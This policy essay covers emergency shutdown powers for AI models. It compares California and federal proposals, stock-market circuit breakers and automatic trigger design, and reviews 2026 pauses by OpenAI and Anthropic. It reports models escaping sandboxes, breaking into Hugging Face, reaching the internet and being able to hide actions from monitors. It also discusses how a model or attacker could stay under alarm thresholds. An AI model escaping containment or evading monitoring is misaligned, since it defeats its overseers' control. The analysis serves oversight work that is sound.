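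Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would require the National Security Agency to examine powerful models for 30 days before their release, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to adopt the agency's recommendations before releasing a model. The same review would apply to a model already in use after a substantial modification. A developer that retrained a model to remove a dangerous behavior might therefore have to wait a month or two before releasing the safer version. The bill would be better with an exception for urgent fixes.

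### State laws in force

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill didn't prescribe particular safety standards. According to an earlier analysis, a July 2025 draft would have required developers to disclose their ability to shut down a model, but not to maintain that ability.

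SB 53 mainly gives California's officials information. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its published plan. If a developer promised in its plan to suspend a model after a certain kind of incident, the threat of a penalty might persuade it to keep that promise, but might also lead a cautious developer to promise less.

Incident reports can arrive late. Under California law, developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat (California State Assembly, 2025). Anthropic launched and withdrew Fable within four days, so a report on the fifteenth day would have been useless for deciding what to do. The law covers only incidents involving deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Some of the recent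 hacking by AI agents may not be covered.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 follow a similar approach. The measures that recur in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and foreign rules, are safety plans, publication of those plans and risk assessments. These may help an official discover a danger, but none restricts a model that is already running. To restrict one, an official would still generally have to go to court.

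New York's S9051B, which became law on 28 October 2026, bans specified companion chatbot features for minors from 1 January 2027. The legislature has already chosen the features and the users, so nobody has to order the restriction during an incident. A provider that can't reliably tell which users are minors may remove the features for everyone, much as ByteDance and Alibaba did in China.

States can also set conditions in their own contracts. In September, Oregon's governor ordered new rules for buying AI and told officials to consider requiring a kill switch for certain systems. A state can probably impose such a condition quickly, but it protects only the state's own use of the model.

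Federal policy could weaken these laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered a federal campaign, including lawsuits by a Justice Department task force, against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) explains that the order can't cancel a state law by itself. A court or Congress would have to do that.

### California's proposed shutdown power

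California currently has no power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous AI model. *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report Newsom released on 18 November 2026, recommends giving the state that power, which the legislature would have to create. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared the report with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts.

According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the model, to use the proposed emergency power. The developer would have the first chance to contain the danger. CalMatters says the power would apply when a company refuses to act, while Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, says it would also apply when a company is unable to. The legislature should cover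 both cases, because a developer may try to contain the danger and fail.

An order would take effect immediately and stay in force while a court reviewed it, unless the developer persuaded a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat, and rescind the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened and update its safety guidance.

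These conditions would have made the June order on Fable much harder to justify. Anthropic had refused to withdraw the model, but officials would also have needed compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe and a reason not to choose a milder measure. Unless the government had stronger evidence than Anthropic says it received, a judge might have suspended the order within days.

The report also proposes requiring developers to show that they can shut a model down. Al Bayan describes containment plans, drawn up with cloud providers, for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent experts would test the plans regularly and check that the model can't resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Officials would learn from a realistic test how long each measure takes, so they wouldn't have to guess in an emergency. Testing would help less with copies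 on servers outside the developer's control, which the report acknowledges are difficult to disable.

Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists shutdown orders and limits on using AI to design more advanced AI among the governor's next steps. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident instead of 15 days. The governor's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and shutdown authority.

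The emergency power would cover only catastrophes. California law sets the threshold at a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. The power would almost certainly not have covered Grok's images of undressed people or GPT-4o's flattery, so officials would still have had to take those cases to court.

### How SB 1047 defined a full shutdown

California's legislature passed an earlier kill-switch requirement in 2024, in SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed the bill. Before training a very large model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill defined this as stopping training and operation of the model and any copies or modified versions the developer controlled. It excluded copies controlled by other people, such as those who had downloaded published weights.

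SB 1047 would also have required the developer to describe when it would carry out a shutdown, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and to undergo yearly outside audits. However, the shutdown requirement covered only the ability to stop everything, so a developer could have met it without being able to disable one tool by itself.

| | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act | California's 2026 report |
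|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | Bill in committee | Recommendation |
| Who decides to stop the model | The developer, or a court | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials, if the developer doesn't contain the danger |
| When | Under conditions the developer sets | After a covered incident | When a catastrophe or loss of control threatens |
| Milder measures | Not required | Orders must be proportionate | Officials must use the least restrictive sufficient measure |

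Unlike the federal bill, the 2026 report's approach would let officials act before an incident, but they would have to predict the incident and which restriction would prevent it.

### Choosing between a tool and the whole model

Suppose California has adopted the recommendations. A developer tells the Office of Emergency Services that agents running on its model have broken into the control systems of six water companies. The developer has banned the accounts involved, but the attacks continue. Every attack it knows of used the model's tool for running code. An official can order the developer to disable that tool or to halt the whole model, which several hospitals also use.

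The tool restriction is clearly milder, so the official has to find out whether it would be enough. The times below are estimates.

| What the official needs to know | Who could find out | How long it might take |
|---|---|---|
| Did all the attacks use the tool? | The developer and the water companies, by comparing logs | 2–4 hours |
| Would agents already running lose the tool? | The developer's engineers, by trying it | Under an hour |
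| Can cloud companies disable it on their copies? | Each company's staff on duty | 1–2 hours |
| Could the agents attack some other way? | Outside testers who already have access | Half a day |
| Is the model hiding what it does? | Outside testers, if anyone | Days |
| What would a halt interrupt? | The developer and its largest customers | A few hours, with gaps |

Most of the quick answers would come from the developer, which would lose money in a halt and so has a reason to call the tool restriction sufficient. The water companies' logs provide a useful check because the developer doesn't control them. But neither their logs nor the developer's reveal attacks that nobody has noticed yet.

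Outside testers could be more impartial, though developers usually hire them. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. California's report suggests that the state could consider assigning auditors itself. It also recommends licensed auditors with continuing access to the models. That access would matter even more when a test is urgent, because a tester who already had it could start within the hour, while one who needed a contract probably couldn't start that day.

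The federal government's testing centre might help, but its budget is only $10 million a year and it has no permanent leader. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) adds that the centre's officials have been asked to report informally to the White House, which could make California reluctant to rely on it. Developers already send the Office of Emergency Services summaries, generally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. The summaries would give the official some background but wouldn't show whether the agents had another way in.

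Even good testing could leave too much doubt. If testers disabled the tool and the agents then failed in all 300 independent attempts to break into a replica of a water system, as many as 1 per cent of similar attempts might still succeed. Agents that made 10,000 attempts a day could break in up to 100 times a day. The official would need a second barrier, such as blocking the agents' internet connections, before calling the restriction sufficient.

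The official also has to decide how sure to be that disabling the tool would work before choosing it over a halt. If there is an 80 per cent chance that it would work, and failure would kill 50 people, the expected number of deaths is 10. Few officials would accept that risk to avoid interrupting a chatbot for an afternoon. But if they always insisted on near certainty, they would order a halt in almost every emergency, and the "least restrictive" test would make little difference in the first few hours.

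It would make more difference later in the day. The official could halt the model at 8:30, let the hospitals use an earlier version that lacks the tool, and replace the halt with a tool restriction once the testers had finished. California's report recommends rescinding an order when the imminent danger has passed, but here the danger would continue while the evidence improved. The legislature should therefore require officials to narrow an order as soon as a milder measure looks sufficient, and to check whether one does at set intervals, perhaps every 12 hours.

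## Setting automatic triggers: lessons from stock-market halts

An official deciding whether to halt a dangerous AI model may need half a day to gather the evidence. American stock exchanges avoid that delay by agreeing in advance with their regulator how far prices can fall before trading stops automatically, so nobody has to judge whether the fall is dangerous. An AI developer could use similar triggers, often called circuit breakers. Stock markets have had them since 1988, so there is evidence on how well they work.

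### Halting the whole market

The exchanges compare the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, with its value at the previous day's close. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) sets out the rules.

| Fall in the index | Effect | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes | 9:30 am to 3:25 pm, once a day |
| 13% | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes | 9:30 am to 3:25 pm, once a day |
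| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day | Any time |

On 12 March 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, the three triggers were 2,549.48, 2,385.00 and 2,193.10, according to Newsquawk's *CIRCUIT BREAKERS [12th March]* (2020). The first trigger is 93 per cent of the previous close, which implies a close of about 2,741.38. The halt went as follows.

1. The index fell to 2,549.48 soon after the market opened.
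2. The exchanges sent out halt messages, and trading stopped in more than 9,000 shares and funds.
3. For at least 15 minutes, traders could place and cancel many kinds of order, but no trades took place.
4. The exchanges held auctions to set new prices, and trading resumed.
5. The index fell further, to about 2,479. The 7 per cent trigger could not act twice in a day, and the next one was still 94 points away, so trading continued.

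If the index had first reached 2,549.48 at 3:30 pm, trading would have continued, which helps the market close in an orderly way at 4 pm.

The exchanges needed several attempts to choose these thresholds. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, made the current rules permanent in 2022. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) gives their history. The first triggers, in 1988, were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, or about 12 and 19 per cent. Share prices then rose so much that by 1996 the same falls were only 4.5 and 7 per cent. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points, but in October 1997 a fall of 4.5 per cent still halted the market, and the industry concluded that this was too small to justify a halt. The exchanges switched to percentages and set the lowest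 trigger at 10 per cent. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the market fell 9 per cent and rebounded without a halt, so the exchanges lowered that trigger to 7 per cent.

### Pausing one stock or one firm

A separate rule for individual stocks, called limit up-limit down, sets a band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most of the day, the band is 5 per cent either way for large companies' shares and 10 per cent for most others, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*. If a large company's shares have averaged $100, nobody can trade them below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

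The band follows the price, so it catches sudden moves but misses slow ones. A stock that fell steadily by 3 per cent every five minutes would lose 31 per cent in an hour without leaving its band. The market-wide rule doesn't have this weakness because it measures declines from the previous day's close.

Firms also need their own controls. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look like mistakes. In August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital made millions of unintended trades in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. While looking for the fault, staff removed new code from seven servers where it was working properly, which increased the losses. If they had first stopped all the firm's orders, they could have looked for the fault without losing more money.

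Since 2018, the EU has required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange they use. They must also be able to tell which algorithm sent each order, and for which trader or client. Cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades, just as stopping an AI agent doesn't recall the emails it has sent.

### What happened when the triggers acted

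The 7 per cent trigger halted the market four times in March 2020.

| Date | Time of the halt | Lowest point that day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Near the opening | −8.01% |
| 12 March | Near the opening | −9.58% |
| 16 March | One second after the opening | −12.18% |
| 18 March | Middle of the day | −9.83% |

The halt procedures mostly worked. Staff from the exchanges and regulators joined a conference call before each halt and stayed on it until trading had resumed. Every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. But about 5,000 options trades went through after the halts began, and the exchanges had to cancel them.

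It is less clear that the halts calmed anyone. The exchanges concluded that they did, because prices became steadier afterwards, but the SEC called the evidence inconclusive. Three of the halts came so early in the day that there was almost no earlier trading to compare with, and prices normally become steadier after the first part of the morning. The SEC did find that the halts appeared to have done no harm.

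*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used detailed trading records from the same four days. It found that the halts made prices more volatile and trading more expensive just after the market reopened, but also increased trading, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen most.

Pauses in single stocks can disrupt trading when there are too many of them. On 24 August 2015, the limit up-limit down rule paused trading more than 1,200 times in fewer than 500 stocks and funds. Many were exchange-traded funds, whose prices should follow those of the shares they own. Traders normally keep the two prices close by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, but they couldn't do this reliably while funds kept pausing and some of the shares hadn't opened. The index fell by only about 5 per cent, so the market-wide rule never applied.

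China's experience was worse. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt after a fall of 5 per cent and closure for the day after a fall of 7 per cent. The market hit the first trigger on 4 and 7 January, two of the system's first four trading days, and closed early both times. Regulators then dropped the system. Wang, Kim and colleagues also judge it a failure in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*. The thresholds were probably too low for a market with such large daily swings, and too close together for the pause at 5 per cent to help much before the fall reached 7 per cent.

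### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

A trading halt is meant to interrupt panic. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares a falling stock market to a bank run, in which people hurry to get out before everyone else does. But a known threshold could itself make people hurry to sell, because anyone who waits may be unable to sell during the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

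In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled a market mathematically with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, prices become much more volatile as the market approaches the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. The team then checked this against trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, as Vereckey explains in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. As the market moved closer to a trigger, trading increased, sharp falls became more likely, and volatility rose at an increasing rate.

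In *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2017) compared 195 pauses in single stocks on the Nasdaq exchange between 2010 and 2014 with 1,755 similarly sharp moves in the same stocks before the pause rule existed. Compared with the earlier cases, volatility was higher in the half hour before a pause and about twice as high for roughly half an hour afterwards. The comparison assumes that the two periods were alike, and they did not differ significantly in normal volatility, trading volume or trading costs. The pauses did tend to stop a price from continuing in the same direction, apparently because they made traders more willing to bet against the trend.

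The exchanges argued in their study that the magnet effect didn't occur in March 2020, since the index kept falling after the halts and settled at levels unrelated to the triggers. This is weak evidence because the effect should appear before a halt. The World Federation of Exchanges' *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* offers better evidence that traders held back just before the halts, but the federation represents exchanges and so has an interest in the result. The magnet effect still seems real in at least some markets, but nobody has shown that it outweighs the benefits of a halt.

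*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds that a trigger based on volatility attracts prices less than one based on the price itself. Hui Chen, one of the authors of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, similarly recommends looking for direct signs that a market has stopped working properly. He saw no obvious signs of this in March 2020 and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

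### What an AI developer could copy

The most useful idea is to choose the threshold and the response before an incident, when nobody is losing money. The history of the Dow triggers suggests setting thresholds relative to normal traffic. If a developer restricts its model after 1,000 suspicious requests an hour and its traffic then doubles, the trigger unintentionally becomes twice as sensitive. A developer should compare current activity with the previous hour, to catch a sudden jump, and with a fixed baseline, to catch a slow rise.

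The exchanges also rehearse halts. At least once a year, the largest trading firms test whether they can receive messages to halt and resume trading, and report any they couldn't process. After a real halt, the exchanges have six months to send the SEC an analysis. They also review any fall of more than 5 per cent, even if it didn't trigger a halt. An AI developer could similarly send a test message to every cloud company that hosts its model, time each response, and investigate incidents that nearly triggered a restriction.

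Restarting needs a plan too. The exchanges reopen with auctions because a price from before the halt may be out of date. Gruetzemacher suggests AI systems should restart in a "safe mode" for checks. For a chatbot, that might mean reopening to 1 per cent of users, with tools turned off.

Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, found that suspending trading in a stock may not improve later trading in that stock but helps stop trouble from spreading to others in a falling market. Pausing one group of AI agents might similarly protect other agents that act on its output, though nobody seems to have tested this.

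### Where the comparison fails

A developer can't observe harm directly, as an exchange can observe prices, so its trigger has to count something else, such as requests that a safeguard classifier flags. That count can change even when the danger doesn't. When Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier in August 2026, the classifier diverted about 85 per cent fewer requests in the company's own tests. A trigger set at three times the old number of diversions would then fire only at about 20 times the new number.

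A market-wide halt in the US applies to every stock exchange at once, but a pause on Anthropic's own servers wouldn't cover Claude on Amazon Bedrock or any stolen copies. Customers could also switch to another company's model. The exchanges were able to cancel the options trades that went through despite a halt in March 2020, but nobody can undo the theft of a hospital's records.

Attackers can stay below a threshold if they know or guess it, for example by spreading requests over thousands of accounts, as Moonshot did. A model deliberately working against its operators might also act slowly enough to avoid reaching the threshold. This is why Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers mainly for accidents.

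A competitor or prankster could also set off the trigger on purpose, cutting off everyone who relies on the model. Sending a chatbot thousands of alarming requests is cheap, unlike pushing the S&P 500 down by 7 per cent. A developer can make this harder by counting established accounts instead of requests, and by requiring evidence from outside its own service before taking stronger measures.

### A three-tier trigger

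Suppose a classifier that looks for requests to break into computer systems flags requests from 100 established accounts in a normal hour. The developer could set triggers like these, whose numbers are all invented.

| Tier | Trigger | Automatic response | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 flagged accounts in an hour | Slow down those accounts and alert the engineer on duty | Lifts itself after an hour if the count has fallen below 200 |
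| 2 | 1,000 flagged accounts in an hour, or 300 and a confirmed attack | Switch off the tool for running code | The engineer and the head of security, after testing |
| 3 | New confirmed attacks 30 minutes after tier 2 began | Suspend the model and move hospitals to an earlier version | A named executive, in stages |

In the third tier, the model would go offline after ten minutes unless the executive stopped the suspension. The gaps between the tiers are wide so that each response has time to work before the next one triggers. The gaps between the tiers of China's stock-market halts were too narrow to allow this.

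The developer also has to decide what happens if the monitoring system breaks. Gruetzemacher argues that a broken circuit breaker should disconnect the system it protects. That rule is sensible for an agent that can move money or attack computers. For a model that helps run an ambulance service, switching automatically to an older model would probably be safer than having no model.

### How many alarms would be false

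Dangerous incidents are rare, so even an accurate trigger can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a developer skips the tiers and suspends its model whenever a single monitor raises an alarm. The monitor checks once an hour, or 8,760 times a year. Two of those hours contain the start of a real incident. The monitor catches 95 per cent of incidents and raises a false alarm in 0.5 per cent of ordinary hours. The share of alarms that are real is:

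share real = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is the chance that an incident starts in a given hour (2 in 8,760), s is the chance that the monitor catches it (0.95), and f is the chance of an alarm in an ordinary hour (0.005). Over a year, the developer can expect 1.9 real alarms and about 44 false ones, so only about 4 per cent of alarms would be real. If each false alarm took the model offline for two hours, users would lose about 88 hours of service a year.

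The developer could wait for a second monitor to agree. Suppose the second catches 90 per cent of incidents and has the same false-alarm rate.

| Trigger | Real alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1.9 | 44 | 4% |
| Two monitors that make unrelated mistakes | 1.7 | 0.2 | 89% |
| Two monitors, where the second repeats a tenth of the first's false alarms | 1.7 | 4.4 | 28% |

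A second monitor helps most if it uses different evidence. A popular hacking film might set off two classifiers that read the same prompts, but it would not affect a water company's logs. However, adding a second monitor also raises the share of incidents that the trigger misses from 5 per cent to about 14. O'Brien and colleagues describe this trade-off between false alarms and missed incidents as a general problem in monitoring AI models.

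False alarms are the main reason to have tiers. Forty-four a year are tolerable if each one slows a few hundred accounts for an hour, but not if each one cuts hospitals off from a model.

A developer can estimate a trigger's false-alarm rate by running it for a while without letting it restrict the model. But a full year without a false alarm would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about three a year. How many real incidents the trigger would catch is even harder to measure, since there may be only one or two. Staged attacks can help measure this if the people staging them don't know the thresholds.

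### Existing proposals and published triggers

The written plans that O'Brien and colleagues recommend leave most decisions to people. Gruetzemacher goes further, proposing automatic breakers at three levels. A single company or data centre would have kill switches, limits on how fast AI systems can make decisions, and points where a person must approve the next step. Governments would be able to order emergency shutdowns across whole industries, and countries would agree on how to act together. Gruetzemacher advises against automatic triggers for the most drastic measures, such as cutting off electricity, because a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe. The exception is extreme cases in which people may have lost the ability to respond. The proposal doesn't give numerical thresholds, so a developer would still have to do most of the work described above.

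No large developer seems to publish a numerical trigger that would automatically restrict a whole model. The high-risk thresholds at which OpenAI may cut off access apply to individual customers. Developers also publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking. These thresholds mostly determine which safeguards a model needs, and people decide whether a model has reached them.

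An AI developer has a good reason not to publish its exact thresholds, because attackers would use them. Stock exchanges have to publish theirs because it would be unfair if only some traders knew when trading was about to halt. The developer's customers mainly need to know what they could lose, how much warning they would get and how long a restriction might last. The developer could publish this and give the exact thresholds to an outside auditor, who could check after each incident whether the trigger had activated when it should have.

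## Whether partial measures speed or delay a shutdown

In the hypothetical three-tier trigger, the developer slows down a few hundred accounts long before it considers suspending the model. That first step may prevent harm while there is still little evidence. It may also lead the developer to believe it has dealt with the problem, and so to suspend the model too late or not at all.

### The case for starting small

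O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for gentle measures, such as filtering some answers, and a high one for shutdown. Suppose a developer suspects a fault that, if real, does $10 million of harm a day. A filter would prevent half of that harm and cost users $100,000 a day, so it is worth using if the chance that the fault is real exceeds 2 per cent. Suspending the model would prevent all of the harm but cost users $4 million a day, so without a filter, the developer should suspend it only if the chance exceeds 40 per cent. Having a filter therefore lets the developer act on much weaker evidence.

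Smaller steps can also make the threat of a shutdown more believable. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, describes enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator normally starts at the bottom, by trying to persuade a company to obey the rules. If the company doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up to warning letters, then civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspending the company's licence and finally revoking it permanently. If the company does cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

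The pyramid works only if the threat of the harshest penalty is credible. A company listens to a polite request partly because it knows what may follow, and if the regulator can't take away its licence, a stubborn company can keep paying fines. But a regulator that can only close companies is also weak, because nobody expects it to close one over a minor breach.

Suppose an AI company would have to spend $50 million to fix a fault, and a suspension would cost it $2 billion. The threat of suspension should persuade the company to fix the fault if it sees more than a 2.5 per cent chance that the regulator will act. If hospitals rely on the model, the company may think the chance is only 1 per cent. Having one of the model's tools disabled would cost the company $200 million, so that threat works only if the company thinks the chance is above 25 per cent. But a regulator that has already disabled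 two tools this year could easily seem that likely to do it again.

Research on American pollution control supports parts of this theory. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) modelled how the Environmental Protection Agency treats repeat air polluters more harshly. They estimated that pollution damage would be 164 per cent higher if the agency imposed the same total fines without escalating. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution from paper mills and found that one additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Milder sanctions that cost the mills no money had no detectable effect. Escalation seems to work, but the lower steps may achieve little unless companies see the regulator use the higher ones.

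### How small steps cause delay

The filter in the example also makes a suspension harder to justify. Because the filter already prevents half the harm, suspending the model would prevent only another $5 million a day, at an extra cost of $3.9 million. The threshold for suspension therefore rises from 40 to 78 per cent.

That is reasonable if the filter works as well as the developer thinks. If it prevents only a tenth of the harm, the right threshold is 43 per cent, and a developer that is 60 per cent sure of the fault would wrongly leave the model running. The developer loses money during a suspension, so it has a reason to overrate its filter.

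Delay can also raise the cost of stopping, because more people come to depend on the model. If the cost of suspension in the example doubled to $8 million a day, replacing the filter with a suspension would not be worthwhile even if the developer were certain the fault was real.

A developer can also always try one more patch. Suppose it thinks the fault is equally likely to be shallow or deep, and that each patch has an 80 per cent chance of fixing a shallow fault but a 10 per cent chance of fixing a deep one. The first patch then has a 45 per cent chance of working. If it fails, the fault is probably deep, and the next patch has only a 23 per cent chance. After two failures, the chance falls to 13 per cent. A developer that ignores earlier failures will keep expecting 45 per cent.

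Officials face a similar temptation, because they can point to a warning or a minor restriction as proof that they have acted. The law may even require them to start small. California's proposed rule could do this by calling for the least restrictive measure that is sufficient. Companies also benefit from visible steps. xAI announced several restrictions on Grok in January 2026 while the private chatbot kept producing sexualised images.

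The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tried a partial measure before grounding the Boeing 737 MAX. After one of the planes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, the FAA ordered airlines to update their instructions to pilots while Boeing worked on the plane's software. That December, the FAA estimated internally that the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. It let the planes keep flying, and in March 2019 another one crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after China and the European Union had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

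General Motors waited much longer to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. In 2005 it told dealers to advise some owners to take heavy items off their key rings, because the weight could turn the switch and stall the car, which could also disable the airbags. The company didn't recall the cars until 2014, and a compensation fund later linked the switch to 124 deaths.

People remember these cases because the mild step failed. When new instructions to pilots solve a problem, hardly anyone hears about it, so we can't judge from famous disasters how often mild action is enough.

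### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI restricted its models repeatedly between July and September 2026. Most of these restrictions applied to training and internal use, and none took away a model that the public was already using.

| Date | What went wrong | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| By early July | A model designed for long tasks got round its limits | Paused staff access, then restored it with monitoring |
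| July | Agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | Paused some training for two weeks and held its largest planned run until 28 August |
| 20 September | A model in training reached the internet | Paused training, testing and internal tool use for its most capable models for 11 days |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of OpenAI's safety standard | Held back its release |

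The model in the first row was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it escaped its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and posted them on a public site. OpenAI then built a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

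The break-in at Hugging Face came from another kind of use, where OpenAI had expected less trouble and taken less care. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on staff use and advanced training runs, and hadn't applied it to every run in which models used tools. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack.

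After the attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer-facing products continued. OpenAI (2026) reported in an update that it had deactivated and encrypted an unreleased prototype involved in the attack and barred researchers from using it. That was close to a full shutdown, and probably easy to order because the prototype had no customers.

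OpenAI's restrictions offer some evidence that early steps led to stronger ones. They spread from one model to a class of training and then to all the company's most capable models. The pauses also seem to have produced improvements. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of attempts, while the newer Astra never did. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that during the September pause, OpenAI's own agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training.

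OpenAI can also stop its models much faster now. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a central system that approves each request from a research task before the model answers. Once someone decides to stop a task, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. If the system breaks, it blocks all requests from research on the most advanced models.

The same events also support the worry that partial measures delay a shutdown. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and 23 days later a model in training used a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot. The monitor caught it, but the isolation around the model had failed again. The September pause was wider than the August one but slightly shorter, and OpenAI itself decided when to end each one.

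Outsiders couldn't fully check those decisions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that two evaluation groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this.

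Of the restricted models, GPT-6.1 Astra was the closest to a public product. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement, for professional use and for building into other products. By then, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep some future models inside the laboratories or stop training more advanced ones, but neither company had announced such a decision for its whole next generation.

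Nobody has shown that a shutdown was necessary, so it is hard to say whether these measures delayed one. OpenAI acted repeatedly and found real faults, which counts in favour of partial measures. But it hasn't yet had to withdraw a model that millions of people use, when users' dependence would matter most.

### Anthropic's changed pledge

A company can guard against delay by promising in advance to stop. Anthropic had pledged to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its safeguards, but in February 2026 it removed that unconditional pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

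Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors raced ahead. The old pledge had provided a moment that would set off an alarm, and Chris Painter, METR's policy director, worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without any such moment.

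Anthropic's argument has some merit, since O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that less cautious firms could benefit when a cautious one withdraws its model. But under the new condition, Anthropic need not pause when its competitors are close, which is when it has the strongest reason to skimp on safety.

In August, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic said it wouldn't have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. It had also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said no incident had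 prompted the postponement.

Anthropic has therefore shown that it can pause without the old pledge, and it chose the pause's length and scope itself. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller experiments continue, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if security hadn't improved enough by January.

### Ways to prevent delay

A regulator could limit a partial measure, such as a filter, to 14 days. If the filter simply lapses after that, the dangerous model returns to full service. If the model instead goes offline unless the developer shows that the filter worked, the deadline forces a decision. However, a late report could then take a safe model away from its users, and engineers would have to spend time gathering evidence that they could have spent fixing the fault.

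A developer could commit in advance to suspending its model after two failed patches. In the earlier example, a third patch would have worked 13 per cent of the time, so this rule would sometimes cause an unnecessary suspension. OpenAI already has a narrower rule for research. If its monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

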